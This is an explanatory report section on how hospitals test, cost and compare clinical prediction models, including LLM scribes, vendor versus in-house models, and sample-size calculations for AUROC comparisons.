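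Testing became more common in 2024. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that the share of hospitals checking accuracy for all or most of their models rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share checking for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 46.7% of hospitals with predictive models did three local checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch) for most or all of their models in 2024, but 32.6% still did none of the three that widely.

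These figures don't measure how good the checks were. A hospital that calculated an AUROC from 15 cases of sepsis could truthfully say it had evaluated its model.

### What a model costs after the first version

Published costs are scarce, and few come from actual accounting records. *Machine Learning in Health Care* reported in 2019 that one institution spent $220,000 to develop, validate and integrate a single tool that finds patients at high risk of needing dialysis. The computing for Lang1 cost a similar amount, $180,000, though NYU's figure leaves out salaries.

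Maintaining a model may cost more than building it. Data engineers have to repair its inputs whenever a laboratory renames a test or the hospital updates its software. Someone also has to watch for drift, retrain the model when it loses accuracy, and test the new version before staff rely on it. *From surveillance to intelligence*, a 2026 review of machine learning for tracking drug-resistant infections, concludes that the larger recurring costs usually come after launch.

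Keeping a model running can be cheap. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* gives figures for a platform that runs existing models on medical images. A software engineer spent six months building it, and hospital IT staff needed about a third of a month each year to maintain it. Computing and storage cost about $5,000 per 10,000 studies. These figures don't include training or retraining a model.

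Estimates for complete programmes are much higher. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients* assumes that a model predicting which cancer patients will need emergency care costs $1 million in the first year, then $200,000 a year to maintain. Nurses and other clinicians to act on the predictions cost another $112,765 a year. The study projects that the model would pay for itself within a year, but that looks optimistic. The projection relies on preventing 119 emergencies a year, which is 35% of the 339 patients the model labels high-risk. That figure would be right only if all 339 would otherwise have had an emergency.

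A hospital that buys a model still pays most of these costs. In the Digital Medicine Society's hypothetical budget for a purchased sepsis model, the first year costs about $800,000, of which the licence is $150,000. Most of the rest pays for connecting the model to the record system, preparing data, and specialist staff, which an in-house model would also need.

Duke's health system built its own sepsis model but chose Epic's for readmission. *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record* (Gallagher, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) reports that Duke also considered an in-house readmission model and products from other companies, and weighed each option's quality, ease of installation and customisation, and running and maintenance costs. The paper doesn't describe testing the options against one another.

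Duke still had to monitor the model it bought. Doctors, case managers, statisticians and project managers met every quarter to review its accuracy and check that its fixed thresholds still flagged the intended share of patients. Over two years and 112,409 patients, the AUROC stayed fairly stable at all three hospitals, with overall values of 0.716 to 0.760.

### When the savings cover the staff

For writing tasks, a health system can save money by building software around an existing language model instead of training its own. Alberta Health Services in Canada did this with a scribe, a tool that turns a recorded consultation into a draft note. The scribe uses GPT-4o in a private cloud. *Berta* (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) puts its running cost at under $30 per physician a month, compared with $99 to $600 for commercial scribes.

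The $30 covers servers, tokens and storage, but not the staff who built and support the tool. The development team included two machine-learning engineers, a project analyst and four emergency physicians. For the 198 physicians in the pilot, the tool would cost about $164,000 a year less than the cheapest commercial product, and that saving might pay for one or two engineers. The planned expansion to 850 physicians would raise the saving to about $704,000 without needing four times as many engineers. The commercial products may also do more, since physicians in Alberta have to copy each note into the record by hand.

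The cost of running a prompted language model depends mostly on how often it makes a prediction. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) lists September 2026 prices from $0.75 per million tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash to $10 for GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, the longest prompts used at Weill Cornell would cost about $1,300 to $17,600 for 100,000 emergency visits. But a deterioration score that updates every 15 minutes needs 96 predictions per patient per day. With prompts of the same length, scoring 500 inpatients would cost about $230,000 to $3.1 million a year. Neither estimate includes any discount for repeated text.

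A small open-weight model avoids those fees. Liu and colleagues used one consumer graphics card to run Qwen3-8B on all 100,000 Weill Cornell visits, which took at most 92 hours for each prompt design. The hospital then has to maintain the hardware and software itself.

### Borrowing another system's model

Hospitals that can't build a model may soon have more options than their health-record supplier offers. In June 2026, Vega Health announced that it would license five models to health systems across the US. The models were built for Parkland Health, a public safety-net system in Dallas that treats many poor or uninsured patients. They include two for sepsis and one that updates its estimate of trauma patients' risk of death every hour, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Vega Health licenses AI models from Parkland Center for Clinical Innovation*.

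Vega's founder, Mark Sendak, helped put Duke's Sepsis Watch into use. According to CAP Today's *Company increases access to AI innovations developed by health care professionals* (2026), the company targets small and mid-sized health systems and offers validation and monitoring as well as models. Validation and monitoring may be as valuable to a small hospital as the models.

Any other hospital that uses a model built at Parkland, an urban safety-net hospital in Dallas, is using a vendor model trained elsewhere. The model may suit another urban safety-net hospital better than one trained at wealthier institutions, but a rural hospital in Montana has little in common with Parkland and would need to test the model like any other purchase.

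### Setting up a fair comparison

A comparison should start with what staff will do with the prediction. At Duke, case managers and clinicians estimated that they could give extra help to 25% of patients leaving hospital, so Duke set the threshold to flag the quarter with the highest scores. They also needed the score before the patient left, which Duke's previous tool couldn't provide. Hospitals can use needs like these to set the alert rate and the time of prediction before they look at AUROCs.

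Each model should then score the same patients at the same moment, using only information that was in the record by then. Using diagnosis codes is a common mistake, because coders often add them after discharge. Someone who built neither model should choose the outcome and write down its definition before the test. Otherwise the outcome may favor one model, as it did in San Diego's test of DETERIO. The hospital should also decide in advance how to count patients whom one model fails to score, because leaving them out could hide the cases that model handles worst.

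The comparison should include an inexpensive baseline, such as NEWS or a logistic regression on a few routine measurements. Liu and colleagues recommend that each hospital test a model that uses only structured data before adopting a language model. If the baseline does as well as the expensive options, the hospital can use the baseline.

The hospital should test every model in the best set-up it could realistically run. For a vendor model, that means the current version, retrained on local data if the company allows it. For a language model, it means a current model with the clinical notes and a carefully written prompt. The hospital should set thresholds for every model and recalibrate it using the same group of its own earlier patients. It should also use those patients to choose between prompts or settings, because picking whichever works best on the test patients inflates the score.

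The test patients should come from a later period than any of the data used for training or adjustment. For example, a hospital might develop and adjust its models on admissions up to the end of 2025 and test them on admissions from 2026. A vendor that retrains its model on the hospital's records has to use the same cut-off.

The models that do best should then run silently on live data, which is messier than stored records. A blood result may arrive two hours late, or a data feed may fail overnight. If the vendor's alert is already on, the comparison is harder because staff responses to the alert change its measured accuracy. Pausing the alert would solve this but may not be acceptable. The hospital could instead compare the models on wards that don't yet use the alert.

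### From PPV to cost

AUROC alone is a poor basis for the final choice. The hospital should report calibration, results for important groups of patients, and PPV at the alert rate it plans to use. When two models flag the same number of patients, the one with the higher PPV also has the higher sensitivity, because:

PPV × patients flagged = sensitivity × patients with the outcome

The number of correct alerts is the number of patients flagged multiplied by the model's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who are readmitted. Suppose a hospital discharges 10,000 patients a year and can give extra help to 2,500 of them, so each model flags 2,500. If the vendor's model has a PPV of 23%, it correctly flags 575 patients. That PPV is realistic, since between 21.7% and 24.8% of flagged patients at Duke returned within 30 days. An in-house model with a PPV of 26% correctly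 flags 650, or 75 more. If extra help prevents one in ten of these readmissions, the in-house model would prevent seven or eight more a year.

If it also costs $200,000 a year more to run, preventing each of those extra readmissions costs about $27,000. A system ten times as large, with the same extra cost, would pay about $2,700 for each. A small hospital could therefore reasonably choose the less accurate model.

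### How many patients the test needs

The precision of an AUROC depends mainly on how many patients had the outcome. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an approximate standard error (SE), where A is the AUROC, n₁ is the number of patients with the outcome and n₀ is the number without it:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Q₁ is the probability that two random patients with the outcome both rank above one without it. Q₂ is the probability that one patient with the outcome ranks above two without it.

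Take an AUROC of 0.80 and an outcome that affects 1% of patients. Q₁ is then 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711 and A² is 0.64. With 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have the outcome:

SE² = [0.16 + 99 × 0.027 + 9,899 × 0.071] / (100 × 9,900) = 0.00071

The standard error is 0.027, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±0.05.

| Patients with the outcome | Total patients at 1% | 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.80 |
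|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2,500 | ±0.105 |
| 100 | 10,000 | ±0.052 |
| 400 | 40,000 | ±0.026 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | ±0.017 |

Nearly all of the error comes from the last term in the brackets, which makes SE² roughly 0.071 / n₁. Adding patients without the outcome barely narrows the interval, and halving it takes four times as many patients with the outcome. A hospital with 2,000 suitable admissions a year would need five years to collect 100 events. Results for subgroups are even less certain. If a subgroup has ten of those 100 events, the interval for its AUROC is about ±0.17.

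### Why to test both models on the same patients

Two models' intervals can overlap even when one model is clearly better. A patient with sepsis who still looks well will probably get a low score from both models. A sample with many such patients lowers both AUROCs but changes the difference between them much less. A paired test, such as DeLong's, takes this into account:

SE of the difference² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂

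Here r is the correlation between the errors in the two AUROCs, which is zero if the models are tested on separate groups of patients. In that case, with 100 events and an AUROC near 0.80, the interval around the difference is ±0.074. If the models are tested on the same patients and r is 0.8, the interval shrinks to ±0.033.

The Weill Cornell comparison shows the benefit of testing both models on the same patients. The shared test set had 231 returning patients, on whom Gemini had an AUROC of 0.746 and the tree-based model 0.723. Each AUROC would have an interval of about ±0.037, so the two intervals overlap heavily. The paired interval for the difference of 0.023 was only ±0.022, just narrow enough to exclude zero. This implies a correlation of about 0.8 between the two AUROC estimates.

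With the same correlation, a hospital would need about 90 events for an 80% chance of detecting a lead of 0.05, and about 560 for a lead of 0.02. If it tested each model on a separate group, it would need about 450 and 2,800 events in each group. The correlation may be lower when two models use very different inputs, as with Vanderbilt's pager messages and Epic's index. The test then needs more patients.

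The same reasoning applies to alerts. Of the 231 returning patients at Weill Cornell, both models caught 134 and both missed 29, so which model catches more depends on the other 68. The trees caught 38 of those and the other model caught 30, a difference that could easily be chance.

A small hospital that will never collect 90 events can still check calibration. If a model predicts 40 deaths in a year and 20 patients die, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the hospital can correct the predicted risks. The hospital would have to pool its test results with those of similar hospitals to find out which of two models ranks patients better.
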